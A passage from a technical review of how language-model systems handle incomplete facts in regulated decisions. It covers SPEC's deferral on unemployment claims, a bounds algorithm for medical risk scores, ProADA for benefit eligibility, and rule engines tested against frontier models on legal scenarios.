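$$G = \{r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by } F\}$$

In principle, the system decides only if $G$ is empty. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names what is missing. If a worker's file documents the employer's policy but not how serious the conduct was or whether the worker intended it, $G$ contains severity and intent, which the adjudicator then has to find out.

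SPEC begins by retrieving the relevant passages of the law and the state's guidance, keeping each one whole. A planning step writes instructions for the particular question, and three "agents" follow them in order. Each agent is a separate call to the same language model with its own task.

The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, further considerations and principles from case law. Its instructions forbid it to assess the case. The second agent compares each item with the file and marks it as satisfied, quoting the supporting words, or as unaddressed. It then uses some fixed guidelines to judge whether each unaddressed item is critical or irrelevant to this claim. For example, a finding about severity needs information on frequency, extent and intent, and a comparison needs actual numbers. A contradiction between the worker and the employer on a decisive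 point counts as a critical gap.

The third agent reviews the other two agents' work. It can overturn an item that the second agent marked as satisfied, and it can conclude that a missing fact can reasonably be inferred from those in the file. If it finds no critical gap, the system goes on to a decision.

Afane and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worker dismissed for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription. Colorado law sets five requirements for such a case. Ordinary models decided correctly when the file covered all five, but they still gave a decision when the researchers removed one from the file. SPEC instead returned "inconclusive" and identified the missing requirement.

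### Results and ablations

The researchers tested SPEC on the 250 Colorado questions, 139 of which lacked one to four critical facts. The four ordinary systems had averaged 15% on these. Larger gaps were easier to notice. GPT 5.2 deferred correctly in 70% of the cases with four facts missing, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in 7% of the cases with only one missing.

They also gave the ordinary models fuller instructions, telling them to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, to assume no unstated facts, and to check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold. To avoid routine questions, they let the models assume that the claimant was available for work and had earned enough to qualify. The table compares some of the set-ups. "Chain of thought" is a prompt that makes the model reason in steps.

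| Set-up | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, plain prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, fuller instructions | 90% | 44% |
| GPT 5.2, plain prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, fuller instructions | 68% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2, fuller instructions and chain of thought | 87% | 57% |
| GPT 5.2, chain of thought with instructions to look for gaps | 74% | 87% |
| SPEC as a single agent | 83% | 75% |
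| SPEC with fixed prompts | 86% | 83% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

The fuller instructions raised GPT 5.2's score on inconclusive cases and lowered it on complete ones, but adding chain of thought largely reversed both changes. With chain of thought or any of four other prompting techniques, including one in which copies of the model debate the answer, it scored 64% or less on inconclusive cases. When the researchers added instructions to look for gaps, its scores with these five techniques rose to between 84% and 96% on inconclusive cases and fell to between 50% and 74% on complete ones.

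SPEC used Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with Sonnet under the fuller instructions. Both got about 90% of the complete cases right, but SPEC reduced premature decisions from 56% to 11% of inconclusive cases, with almost no increase in over-deferral.

Afane and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When one agent did all three jobs, accuracy on inconclusive cases was 75%. It was 73% when only the first two agents were merged and 70% when only the last two were. The researchers conclude that the independent review at the end matters most, but the evidence for this is thin because the difference between 70% and 75% is about seven cases. The results do show that a single agent with a checklist did much better than Sonnet with fuller instructions, and that splitting the work among three agents added another 14 points. Accuracy was six points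 lower with fixed prompts than with prompts written for each question. Some agencies might accept that loss in return for instructions they can review in advance.

### How far SPEC is a hard rule

SPEC's software enforces the order of the steps, so the model can't issue a decision before the review is finished. But whether the system then goes ahead depends on the model's judgment. The model draws up the list of requirements, judges whether the file satisfies them and decides which gaps matter. If it leaves out a requirement and the third agent doesn't catch the omission, the system will find no gap and may decide too early. An agency could reduce this risk by having its own lawyers write the checklist for common types of claim, but it would have to update the checklist whenever the law changes.

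The checklist also has only two marks, satisfied and unaddressed, so a requirement that the facts contradict ends up in $G$ along with one that the file never mentions. An agency can refuse a claim without further questions if the claimant clearly missed a filing deadline that has no exceptions, but if the file gives no filing date, the agency has to find it out. The agents evidently used judgement to tell these cases apart, because SPEC got 90% of the ineligible cases right. Three-valued extraction would record the difference explicitly.

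Whether a gap is critical depends partly on whether the missing fact could change the outcome. SPEC leaves this question of determinability to the model. The Colorado test has no separate group of cases that are incomplete but already determinable, like the Apgar example, so the 89% on complete cases is weak evidence of whether SPEC would ask for facts that no longer matter. Some requirements also require judgment, such as whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", and a file can contain every listed fact and still leave that judgment open.

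The test is further limited because the researchers made the inconclusive cases by deleting facts from complete ones, which leaves clear gaps. Real files tend to be vague or contradictory instead, and people may disagree about whether a fact is relevant at all. SPEC also accepts whatever the file states unless something else in the file contradicts it, so an employer's unsupported claim that it had warned the worker would count as a warning. A paid tax preparer has to do more than this checklist does and question implausible answers, as with the 22-year-old who reports sons of 10 and 11.

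The researchers did not test SPEC on live claims or with adjudicators who could ask follow-up questions. Other teams can reuse the questions and code, but Colorado's internal guidance is confidential, which makes the full result harder to reproduce.

The choice of model still matters with SPEC. Of the six models tested, Gemini 3 leaned towards deciding and GPT 5.2 towards deferring, much as they had without it. An agency that moves to a newer model therefore can't assume that the 89% will carry over.

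SPEC's advantage also depends on the mix of cases. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which Colorado's adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, whereas 56% of the test questions were inconclusive. They suggest that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be greater in practice. That is true against the plainly prompted models, but GPT 5.2 with fuller instructions would get about 87% of such a caseload right, so SPEC's lead over it would shrink from nine points to two. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every claim in that caseload would also score 87%.

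A better measure for an agency is the share of SPEC's issued decisions that are premature, which was about one in eight in the test. Suppose instead that 870 of every 1,000 claims need more facts and that SPEC's error rates stay the same. SPEC would then issue about 96 premature decisions and about 116 correct ones on claims that were ready, so more than 40% of its decisions would be premature. This is a rough estimate, since adjudicators may sometimes ask for facts they don't need, and real gaps may be easier or harder to spot than the constructed ones.

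## Working out in code which questions to ask

SPEC relies on a language model to judge whether a missing fact could change the decision. If the rule is precise enough to program, ordinary code can work this out exactly and ask only for the facts that matter.

Models tend to base this judgement partly on how much relevant information they have. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues followed up their clinical test in *When to Stop Asking* (2026), where they showed five models pairs of incomplete patient descriptions. In each pair, the known facts settled one patient's risk category but not the other's, and the model had to pick the settled case. The researchers then added a relevant fact to the unsettled case that left it unsettled. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34% to 53%, about the same as guessing. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead lowered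 the error rate to 27%, so the extra length doesn't explain the rise.

Extended reasoning made all five models more accurate, but the bias persisted. The added fact raised Claude Opus 4.5's error rate by 10 points without reasoning and by 11 points (from 12.5% to 23%) with it. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 got 1.7% of the original pairs wrong and 5% after the addition, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The best of the five can make this judgement fairly well on short cases with extended reasoning. Code gets the judgement right every time if the encoded rule and the facts are correct. It also costs almost nothing to run and leaves a calculation that an official can check.

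### The bounds algorithm

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built a system of this kind for medical scores. The author, an emergency physician in Chile, uses a language model to read the notes and code for the steps after that:

1. The model fills in a form with one entry for each fact the score uses. It marks the fact as present, absent or unknown, gives any value and unit, and copies the shortest passage in the note that supports the entry.
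2. Code searches the note for each quoted passage. If the exact words aren't there, it changes the entry to unknown. It also converts units and rejects implausible values.
3. Code calculates the scores that are still possible.
4. If they all fall in the same risk category, code returns that category and stops.
5. Otherwise, code finds the unknown facts that could change the category, asks the clinician about one of them, records the answer and returns to step 3.

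Step 2 catches invented quotations, but it doesn't catch a misreading of a real one.

For a score in which an absent item earns no points, let $K$ be the points already established, $U$ the set of unknown items and $a_i$ the points for item $i$. The lowest and highest possible totals are

$$S_{\min} = K, \qquad S_{\max} = K + \sum_{i \in U} a_i$$

As in the earlier clinical test, the case is settled if both totals fall on the same side of the threshold $T$. If it isn't, an unknown item $j$ is worth asking about only if the other unknown items could add some number of points $s$ for which

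$$K + s < T \leq K + s + a_j$$

That is, the patient must be below the threshold without item $j$ and reach it with item $j$, for at least one combination of the other answers. Code can check this by trying every combination.

On the CHADS2 stroke score, for example, a total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old woman has heart failure, but nobody has recorded the other three of the score's five items, which are high blood pressure, diabetes and previous stroke. Her age and heart failure give her two points, so her total lies between two and six. She is at high risk whatever the missing facts are, so the code asks no questions.

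Suppose a man of 70 has high blood pressure and no heart failure, but his diabetes and stroke history are unknown. He has one point, and his total could be anything from one to four. Both questions matter because diabetes alone would raise his total to two and a stroke alone would raise it to three, and either total would put him at high risk. The code stops if either answer is yes. If both are no, his total stays at one, which is below the threshold.

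Suppose instead that his blood pressure is normal. He then has no points and a possible total of zero to three, so the result is still undecided. But diabetes can no longer change it. If he has had no stroke, diabetes gives him only one point, which is too few for high risk. If he has had a stroke, he is already at high risk. The code therefore asks only about the stroke. A checklist of missing items would include both stroke and diabetes whether his blood pressure was high or normal.

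The same approach works for rules without points, because code can run the rule on every combination of possible answers and check whether the result changes. The number of combinations doubles with each unknown yes-or-no fact. Twenty such facts give about a million combinations, which is manageable for a simple rule, but forty give about a trillion, so a large statute needs a more efficient search.

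### Which question to ask first

For the man of 70 with high blood pressure, a yes to either question is enough to reach the threshold, so the code should start with the question more likely to get a yes. If he has a 20% chance of having diabetes and a 10% chance of having had a stroke, starting with diabetes takes 1.8 questions on average, because the code needs a second question 80% of the time. Starting with stroke takes 1.9. Diabetes should therefore come first, even though a stroke scores twice as many points.

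The best order also depends on what each answer costs. *The Stochastic Score Classification Problem* (Gkenosis, Grammel and colleagues, 2018) studies how to order medical tests so that a doctor can stop as soon as the risk category is certain. If a single yes settles the matter, taking the tests by increasing $c_i/p_i$ gives the lowest average cost, where $c_i$ is the cost of a test and $p_i$ the probability of a yes. Suppose checking for diabetes requires a blood test that costs five times as much as a question about strokes. The ratio is then 5/0.2 = 25 for diabetes and 1/0.1 = 10 for stroke, so the stroke question should come first, which gives an average cost of 5.5 instead of 5.8.

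If every condition has to hold, one "no" is enough to decide the outcome, and the right ratio is $c_i/(1-p_i)$. The building policy described earlier restores cover for a defective component only if the defect damaged other parts and the builder didn't know about it. Suppose 70% of such claims involve damage to other parts, and the builder was unaware of the defect in 95% of all such claims. An insurer that asks about the damage first needs 1.7 questions on average, compared with 1.95 if it first asks whether the builder knew.

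Many scores fit neither pattern, and when items carry different numbers of points, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best order quickly for every long list. This hardly matters for CHADS2, because its five items can each be only yes, no or unknown. That gives 243 possible states of the file, and code can work out the best next question for each one. For longer scores with two categories, one method that Gkenosis and colleagues describe costs, on average, at most three times as much as the best order.

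These results assume that the facts are independent, but real risk factors tend to occur together. A wrong estimate makes the code ask more questions than it needs to, but it doesn't change the decision, because the code still stops only when one category is left.

An agency might still prefer to ask everyone questions in the same order. *Simple Algorithms for Stochastic Score Classification with Small Approximation Ratios* (2022) studies this design, in which the tests follow a fixed order and stop once the category is certain. The average cost of testing this way is at most a constant multiple of that of the best adaptive order. A fixed order also makes it easier for a lender to show that it didn't question one group more closely than another.

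### A test on 1,200 emergency cases

Vera Zúñiga tested the bounds algorithm in September 2026 on 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators. The calculators cover chest pain (HEART), pneumonia (CURB-65), suspected sepsis (qSOFA), blood clots in the lung (PERC and Wells) and kidney function for drug dosing (Cockcroft-Gault). Each fact had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and Zúñiga sampled cases so that half the notes lacked enough information to determine the category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which included traps such as values from an earlier visit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, extracted the facts, and a program that had all the true values played the clinician.

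The study compared five policies. "Ask for everything" requests every missing fact. "Bounds" is the algorithm above. "Bounds with checks" also orders the questions by value and asks the clinician to confirm any critical fact that the model extracted with less than 90% confidence. "Missing is normal" treats any missing fact as a normal finding, as does MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for these calculations. "Agent" uses Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, which reads the note itself and chooses at each turn whether to ask, run the calculator or answer.

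The table also shows a second run with a noisy clinician, who couldn't answer 10% of the questions, answered 5% wrongly and sometimes gave a range instead of a number. A withheld decision counts as wrong in the accuracy figures, and under-triage means assigning a lower-risk category than the true one.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per case | Premature decisions | Under-triage | Accuracy, noisy | Premature, noisy |
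|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for everything | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Bounds | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Bounds with checks | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Missing is normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 40.0% | 8.5% | 88.0% | 38.7% |
| Agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 2.7% |

The bounds algorithm was as accurate as asking for everything and needed about half as many questions, because 48% of the questions under "ask for everything" couldn't have changed the category. In these ideal conditions, it had almost no advantage over the agent, which was just as accurate and asked only slightly more questions, although 9.5% of the agent's questions were irrelevant. On a set of messier notes, full of abbreviations and typing errors, the agent was more accurate than the algorithm with Haiku (99.8% against 98.6%), because Haiku made more reading errors.

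The difference was clearer with the noisy clinician. The agent sometimes decided before it had enough information. The code never did, largely because it can't return a category while two are still possible. This design doesn't protect against a misread note. Haiku recorded an unmentioned finding as absent about once in every 45 cases, which explains most of its small loss of accuracy.

In the noisy run, a hospital choosing by accuracy alone would have picked "missing is normal", the most dangerous of the five policies. It rarely asked a question, so it rarely received "don't know" for an answer and almost always gave a decision. But it placed 8.4% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.3% for the bounds algorithm.

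Asking clinicians to confirm extracted facts helped little here because Haiku made few errors. Confirming every critical fact extracted with less than 99% confidence raised the number of questions per case from 0.90 to 1.71 but made only two more of the 1,200 decisions correct.

Vera Zúñiga ran the extraction and the bounds calculation on 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, and only 52% contained enough information to settle the category. The share was 90% for PERC, where one failed criterion settles the result, and 13% for HEART. Treating missing findings as normal gave the right category in 69% of the reports. In 7% of the reports, extraction errors led the code to rule out the true category, and the calculation would not have revealed this. Doctors don't write case reports to fill in scores, so the figures for ordinary hospital notes may well differ.

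The study is a preprint by a single author, who also checked the encoding of all six calculators. No human clinician answered any of the questions. Claude models both wrote and read the notes, and a small side test suggests this may have added about three points to accuracy. The comparison between policies is more reliable than the absolute scores because most of the policies worked from the same extracted facts.

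### Letting a missing value trigger the question

Calculating the bounds requires a rule that somebody has already encoded. Encoding the rules is manageable for six medical scores, but an adviser on public benefits may need to cover dozens of programmes whose rules change every year. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, had a language model write the code as well.

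Their system, ProADA, adapts a technique from older legal software. Docassemble's *Interview logic* explains that this program for building guided interviews runs the legal rule as code and, whenever it reaches an undefined variable, looks for the question that defines it. Suppose people qualify for a benefit if they are 60 or older or have a disability. The software needs the person's age first, so it asks for that. If the answer is 67, the condition is already true and the software never asks about disability.

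In ProADA, GPT-4o reads the plain-English requirements of each benefit and writes a Python function that decides eligibility. The system runs the function on an empty record of the applicant, and the function fails at the first fact it needs. The system catches the error and passes the name of the missing fact to a language model, which turns it into a question. The model converts the reply into one of the values the function accepts. The system stores that value and runs the function again from the start, repeating the process until the function returns an answer for every benefit.

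To test it, the researchers built BeNYfits, a benchmark based on 82 benefits in New York City. One set of 56 invented households covers as many routes to qualifying or failing as possible, and a second set of 25 follows population statistics. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the applicants. The score is F1, which combines the share of "eligible" verdicts that were right with the share of eligible cases that the system found. The table shows the average of the two sets.

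| System | F1 | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 36.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 38.1 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before each step | 35.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning before each step | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| ProADA with Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 20.1 |
| ProADA with GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

ProADA did much better than prompting, and even with a small model asking the questions it beat much larger models that worked without code. Its results were still far too poor for real claims. On the more varied households, it found only 39% of the benefits people qualified for and classified 63% of household-benefit pairs correctly. One of the researchers did the same task on 39 pairs and got 90% right. The models also date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. Given how well Opus 5.5 performed as an agent in the emergency test, the gap between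 prompting and code has probably narrowed.

Some errors came from asking about facts that don't exist. When a benefit concerned childcare, for example, models asked for the child's age without checking whether the household had a child. *On the Semantics of “null” in DMN*, which concerns a standard notation for decision tables, distinguishes a value that is unknown from one that doesn't exist. Code that treats the two alike will keep asking a childless applicant for a child's birthday.

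Asking a question whenever the code reaches a missing value also does less than the bounds algorithm. Code that adds up the five CHADS2 items would stop to ask for each one, unless the programmer included a check for an early result. The questions also follow the order of the code. In the benefit for people who are 60 or older or have a disability, the system asks for age first, even if the applicant has mentioned a disability that would make them eligible.

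Toles and colleagues report that ProADA can't recover when an applicant replies "I don't know", which is its most serious weakness. Its functions accept only the values they were written to expect, and the instructions to GPT-4o forbid default values, so the system has no way to record the reply and move on. A bounds calculation would leave the age unknown, ask about the disability and, if the applicant had one, finish the case.

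### Separating the choice from the wording

In both ProADA and the bounds algorithm, code chooses whether to ask or answer, and the language model at most writes the question. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) proposes this separation for language-model systems in general. One component estimates whether the information is sufficient. A fixed policy uses that estimate to choose an action, such as answering, asking, searching further or escalating to a person. A model writes text only after that choice is made. When something goes wrong, the log shows which part failed.

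One of Sun's experiments shows why the separation helps. A model had to decide whether the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question or whether it should fetch more. On questions that required more searching, a single prompt for both assessing the passages and choosing whether to search succeeded about one time in eight. When the same model only rated whether the passages were sufficient, and a fixed threshold determined whether to search, the system succeeded almost nine times in ten. In 64% of the single prompt's failures, the model had written that the answer was missing and then stopped searching anyway. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro identified what was missing in the pancreatitis patient's case but answered anyway.

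The question itself needs a constraint too. In another experiment, the system had to schedule a meeting from an incomplete request. When only the meeting's length was missing, a system using Llama 3 8B correctly chose to ask a question, but sometimes asked for the start time, which it already had. It succeeded in 75% of these runs. Once Sun restricted the questions to fields on the list of missing information, it succeeded in all of them.

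These were artificial tasks with small models, and Sun accepts that stronger models may close some of the gap. In several of the tests, a model also estimated whether there was enough information to answer, so a fixed policy could still act on a wrong estimate. Where the rule is fully encoded, the bounds calculation can replace that estimate. The policy for a regulated decision could then be to answer if only one result is possible, ask if someone can supply a fact that would matter, and otherwise escalate to a person, though Sun's experiments did not test escalation.

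### What questions cost the applicant

Counting questions is a crude measure of burden. BeNYfits counts a question about someone's age the same as one about their HIV status, though some of its programmes depend on HIV status and others on domestic violence or drug use. An agency could give such sensitive questions a higher weight $c_i$, so that the code leaves them until last and often doesn't need them. ProADA also offers some protection, because the commercial model that writes the code receives only the rules. A model on the agency's own computers can handle the answers. With Llama 3.1 70B in that role, the F1 score was 51.8, a loss of about four points.

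Applicants who want several benefits can also save time if the system reuses their answers. For example, age affects 53 of the 82 New York programmes. Toles and colleagues found that models wasted turns on narrow questions, such as whether an applicant's income was below $69,900, when asking for the actual income would have helped with other programmes too. But the narrow question collects less personal data, so it may be the better choice under data protection law when someone applies for a single benefit.

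When questions are sent by letter, the number of exchanges may matter more than the number of questions. For the man of 70 with high blood pressure, asking about diabetes first and about the stroke only if necessary means 0.2 fewer questions on average. But if each question were a letter with a ten-day reply period, it would add a second wait in 80% of such cases. A benefits agency would usually do better to run the relevance check once and put every question that could matter in one letter. An emergency doctor can ask one question at a time, and has more reason to, because a needless question takes time and a needless invasive test can injure the patient.

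Shortening a form without checking which facts matter can make its results less accurate. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the United States, notes that the short screening tools on benefits websites may reduce accuracy as well as effort. The bounds algorithm avoids this trade-off because it skips only questions that can't affect the result.

Asking only the questions that affect the result can still leave out facts that are needed later. If an agency refuses a claim on the first condition that fails, it has no findings on the remaining conditions, and if the claimant overturns that finding on appeal, the agency has to start asking again. Some duties also require facts that don't change the result, such as the questions and answers that a tax preparer must record for the earned income credit. The designer can add a short list of facts that the system always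 collects.

### When nobody can supply the fact

Some facts can't be obtained by the time a decision is due. In the emergency test, the troponin result, a measure of heart damage, was not yet available in 10% of cases. The noisy clinician lowered the accuracy of every policy that regularly asked questions by 12 to 16 points, mostly by answering "don't know" to the one question that mattered.

The first step is to mark the fact as unobtainable and ask any other question that could settle the case. If the man of 70 doesn't know whether he has had a stroke, a diagnosis of diabetes is enough to put him at high risk. If he doesn't have diabetes, his total is either one or three and no further question will help.

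For cases like this, Vera Zúñiga recommends assigning the highest-risk category that is still possible. With the noisy clinician, this kept under-triage below 1% but put 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category. The author calls that the safe direction, which is fair if the extra care does little harm. It is less clearly safe for CHADS2, because a high score is a reason to prescribe blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The system should at least record that the category is a precaution and name the missing fact, so that a doctor doesn't mistake the category for a finding.

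Benefit claims have no comparably safe default. Refusing a claim because a fact is missing may leave an eligible person without income, and approving it may leave an ineligible person in debt to the agency. Toles and colleagues advise designers to weigh the harm of wrongly accepting people against the harm of wrongly refusing them, and not to let an AI system make the final determination. For many regulated decisions, the law already specifies what happens when a fact is missing. US officials decide a disability claim on the available evidence, while an EU investment adviser must withhold the recommendation.

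Oracle's guidance for writing policy rules forbids conditions such as "if the income is not known, refuse" and calls them dangerous. Such a condition is true until somebody enters the income and false afterwards, so the result depends on the order in which facts are entered. An application could be refused on Monday because a clerk hadn't yet typed in a payslip that arrived on Friday.

A safer rule depends on events that the agency can date: it sent a request naming the missing fact, and the reply period ended without a reply. Oracle's *Determining an Attribute's Value* describes a report that can help with the request by listing what the engine still needs whenever a result is unknown. The engine should run again when a reply arrives, since other facts may have changed in the meantime. The docassemble documentation gives the example of someone who begins a legal complaint one day before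 the filing deadline, takes a few days to find their medical bills and finishes a week after the deadline. Because the software reapplies its rules each time a page loads, it detects that the deadline has passed, even though the user's original answer about it was correct.

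## Letting the model read and code apply the rules

Once a file contains every relevant fact, code can reliably apply the rule to those facts if the rule is written in a form a computer can run. In the 1980s, the team that encoded the British Nationality Act had to write that form by hand. A language model can now write the first draft, which makes the approach practical for many more rules but adds a new source of errors.

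### From legal text to a program

Simpson and colleagues describe a pipeline of this kind, which their company uses to prepare immigration assessments for solicitors:

1. Software collects the statute and official guidance and labels each passage with a reference, such as its schedule and paragraph.
2. A language model drafts the rules in a restricted programming language and cites the label of the passage behind each one.
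3. A program checks that each citation leads to a real passage. If the model cited nothing, or a passage that doesn't exist, the program substitutes the passage with the most similar wording, which may be the wrong one.
4. Specialists write test cases, each pairing an applicant's facts with the outcome they expect. The draft rules must pass these tests, and details of any failure go back to the model for another attempt.
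5. The software stores the approved rules as a fixed version. For each new applicant, a solver applies them to the facts and returns the result along with the rules and clauses that produced it.

The solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. When every fact is known, a few lines of ordinary code would give the same answer. A solver can also find problems in the rules themselves, such as two rules that contradict each other or an exemption that nobody could meet.

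The company guarantees only the last step. If the model misreads the statute when it drafts the rules, and the test cases don't expose the mistake, the solver will apply the wrong rule. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that no independent reviewer has compared the generated rules with authoritative readings of the law.

### A nested exception worked through

The invented spacecraft statute from the tests shows what the solver has to calculate. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, but people aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital.

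Let $A$ mean that the applicant has the hours and the licence, $B$ that she is 60 or over, and $C$ that the mission is orbital. She passes this part of the test if

$$A \lor (B \land \neg C)$$

In words, she either meets the requirement or is old enough for the exemption and not going into orbit. If $A$ is true, she passes whatever her age and mission. If $A$ is false, there are four possibilities:

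| 60 or over ($B$) | Orbital mission ($C$) | Exempt ($B$ and not $C$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Fails |
| No | Yes | No | Fails |
| Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fails |

The table also shows which test cases the specialists need. A model that overlooked the words about orbital missions would encode the rule as $A \lor B$ and wrongly pass the applicant in the bottom row. A model that read them as another exemption would write $A \lor B \lor C$, which wrongly passes that applicant and the one in the second row. Both versions are right about everyone else. A test suite could therefore contain hundreds of applicants and still miss both mistakes if none of them was over 60, lacked a licence and was going into orbit.

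The statute has one more level. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, regardless of age or mission. If $D$ stands for this condition, the formula becomes

$$A \lor (B \land \neg C) \lor D$$

For a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, $A$ is false because he has no licence and $B$ is false because of his age, but $D$ is true, so he passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rejected him in all three attempts. They seem to have treated the exemption for experienced pilots as also depending on age.

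### Testing models against the engine

The full test has 225 scenarios: 99 on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on the spacecraft statute and 58 on an invented building-insurance policy. The engine gave the expected answer every time. This is weak evidence of its accuracy in practice, because the expected answers follow the authors' own encoding of the rules, and the engine is their company's commercial product. The test also doesn't measure how well a language model drafts rules, because people wrote the encodings used in it.

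The results for the models are more informative. The frontier models got every citizenship scenario right. On the other two sets, Simpson and colleagues ran some of the models in March and again in April, when they also added 16 insurance scenarios:

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not retested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
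| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |

After the March run, the team tried to fix Opus 4.6's spacecraft errors by revising the prompt. They told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The model now approved people with 499 flight hours, people with expired medical certificates, and people over 60 on orbital missions. With the revised prompt, GPT-5.4 made one mistake instead of none.

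This result is striking, but it comes from a single prompt. The team planned to test three others, including one with worked examples, but had not done so by July. Most of the errors the prompt was meant to fix had also disappeared by April without it.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes between March and April to the providers, who announced no new version under either model name. That is the most likely explanation for Opus 4.6, which had failed consistently before. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4, which had failed only twice before, and Sonnet 4.6's small decline could easily be due to chance. The team has also corrected its own measurements. It first reported that GPT-5.3 got 27% of a set of insurance cases right, then found that its test program had been cutting off the model's answers and that the true figure was 64%. It withdrew a GPT-5.4 result because no saved script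 could reproduce it. A later attempt to retest GPT-5.3 failed because OpenAI had stopped offering the model under that name.

By April the insurance scenarios no longer separated the engine from the best models, so the team wrote 20 harder ones. The engine again got them all right. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting, where it answered every scenario without extended reasoning, and all 20 when the team raised its reasoning effort to "low". Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. With only 20 scenarios, these scores are too close to rank the models, but they show that a setting can determine whether a model gets a difficult case right.

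All three imperfect configurations failed the same scenario. Builders on a £200 million project had damaged sound property to reach a defective part. The policy covers such damage on projects of that size, but only if the claim passes an earlier condition. This claim didn't pass because the damage had not resulted from the defect. The models approved the claim anyway. Simpson, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios and their answers, and no insurance specialist has checked them.

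### A test on other people's questions

The team also tested the pipeline on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks written by other researchers. This is a better test of the whole pipeline, because a model drafted the rules from each task's description and Sonnet 4.6 had to extract the facts from prose before the engine could apply the rules. The team compared the pipeline with models that answered the questions directly on 949 cases across nine tasks.

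They chose three of the tasks because the rules had several distinct conditions. One asks whether evidence is hearsay, which depends on whether someone made a statement, whether they made it out of court, and whether a party is using it to prove what it asserts. They picked the other six at random, and most of these ask only whether a clause or a post belongs to a certain category. Adding up the published counts gives these scores:

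| Set-up | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the engine | 97% | 95% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 76% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 90% | 60% |

GPT-5.4's 60% score is mostly due to the prompt. On one of the random tasks, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions. When the team removed the worked examples from that prompt, its score rose from 54% to 93%.

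Across all nine tasks, the engine's lead over each model was statistically significant. On the random tasks alone, its lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. That fits the theory behind the engine, since code adds little when a rule has only one condition and the result depends entirely on reading the text.

The lead on the three chosen tasks is harder to interpret because the team adjusted the pipeline's hints using all the test questions for those tasks, and the models working alone got no such hints. On the hearsay task, the engine also helped the stronger model less, raising Opus 4.7 from 83% to 86% and Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 90%.

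### Larger sets of rules

A statute or benefits manual may contain hundreds of rules, of which only a few apply to a given person. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), who were not selling a product, tested this situation in *RuleWeaver*. They gave 11 models a written scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, and each answer depended on five of the rules. Some rules set conditions, some made exceptions and some took priority over others.

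Another model scored the answers out of 100. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 54, on scenarios whose rules came from a single type of document. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 50, when the rules came from different types, such as contracts and government reports. The models did worst on rules with exceptions, which they applied correctly 35% of the time. They applied the type of rule they handled best correctly only 43% of the time, so exceptions are only a small part of the difficulty.

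The number of reasoning steps mattered more. Average scores fell from 68 when the longest chain had two steps to 40 with three and 31 with four. Irrelevant rules also lowered scores. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 41 when it saw only the five rules it needed and 25 when it saw all 200. About two-thirds of the answers that cited all five needed rules still misapplied at least one.

These scores probably understate what the same models can do. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although reasoning should help most with long chains of rules. Answers also lost points if their intermediate steps didn't match the reference, even if the conclusion was right. A model wrote the 96 scenarios, though people checked them. Human scores agreed fairly well with the automatic ones, with rank correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84.

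Yu and colleagues' results show a weakness in the models, but not that code does better, because they did not test a rule engine. The 195 irrelevant rules wouldn't interfere with an engine's work, because it can evaluate them all. But someone would first have to encode all 200 rules and define the facts each one depends on.

### Which steps gain from code

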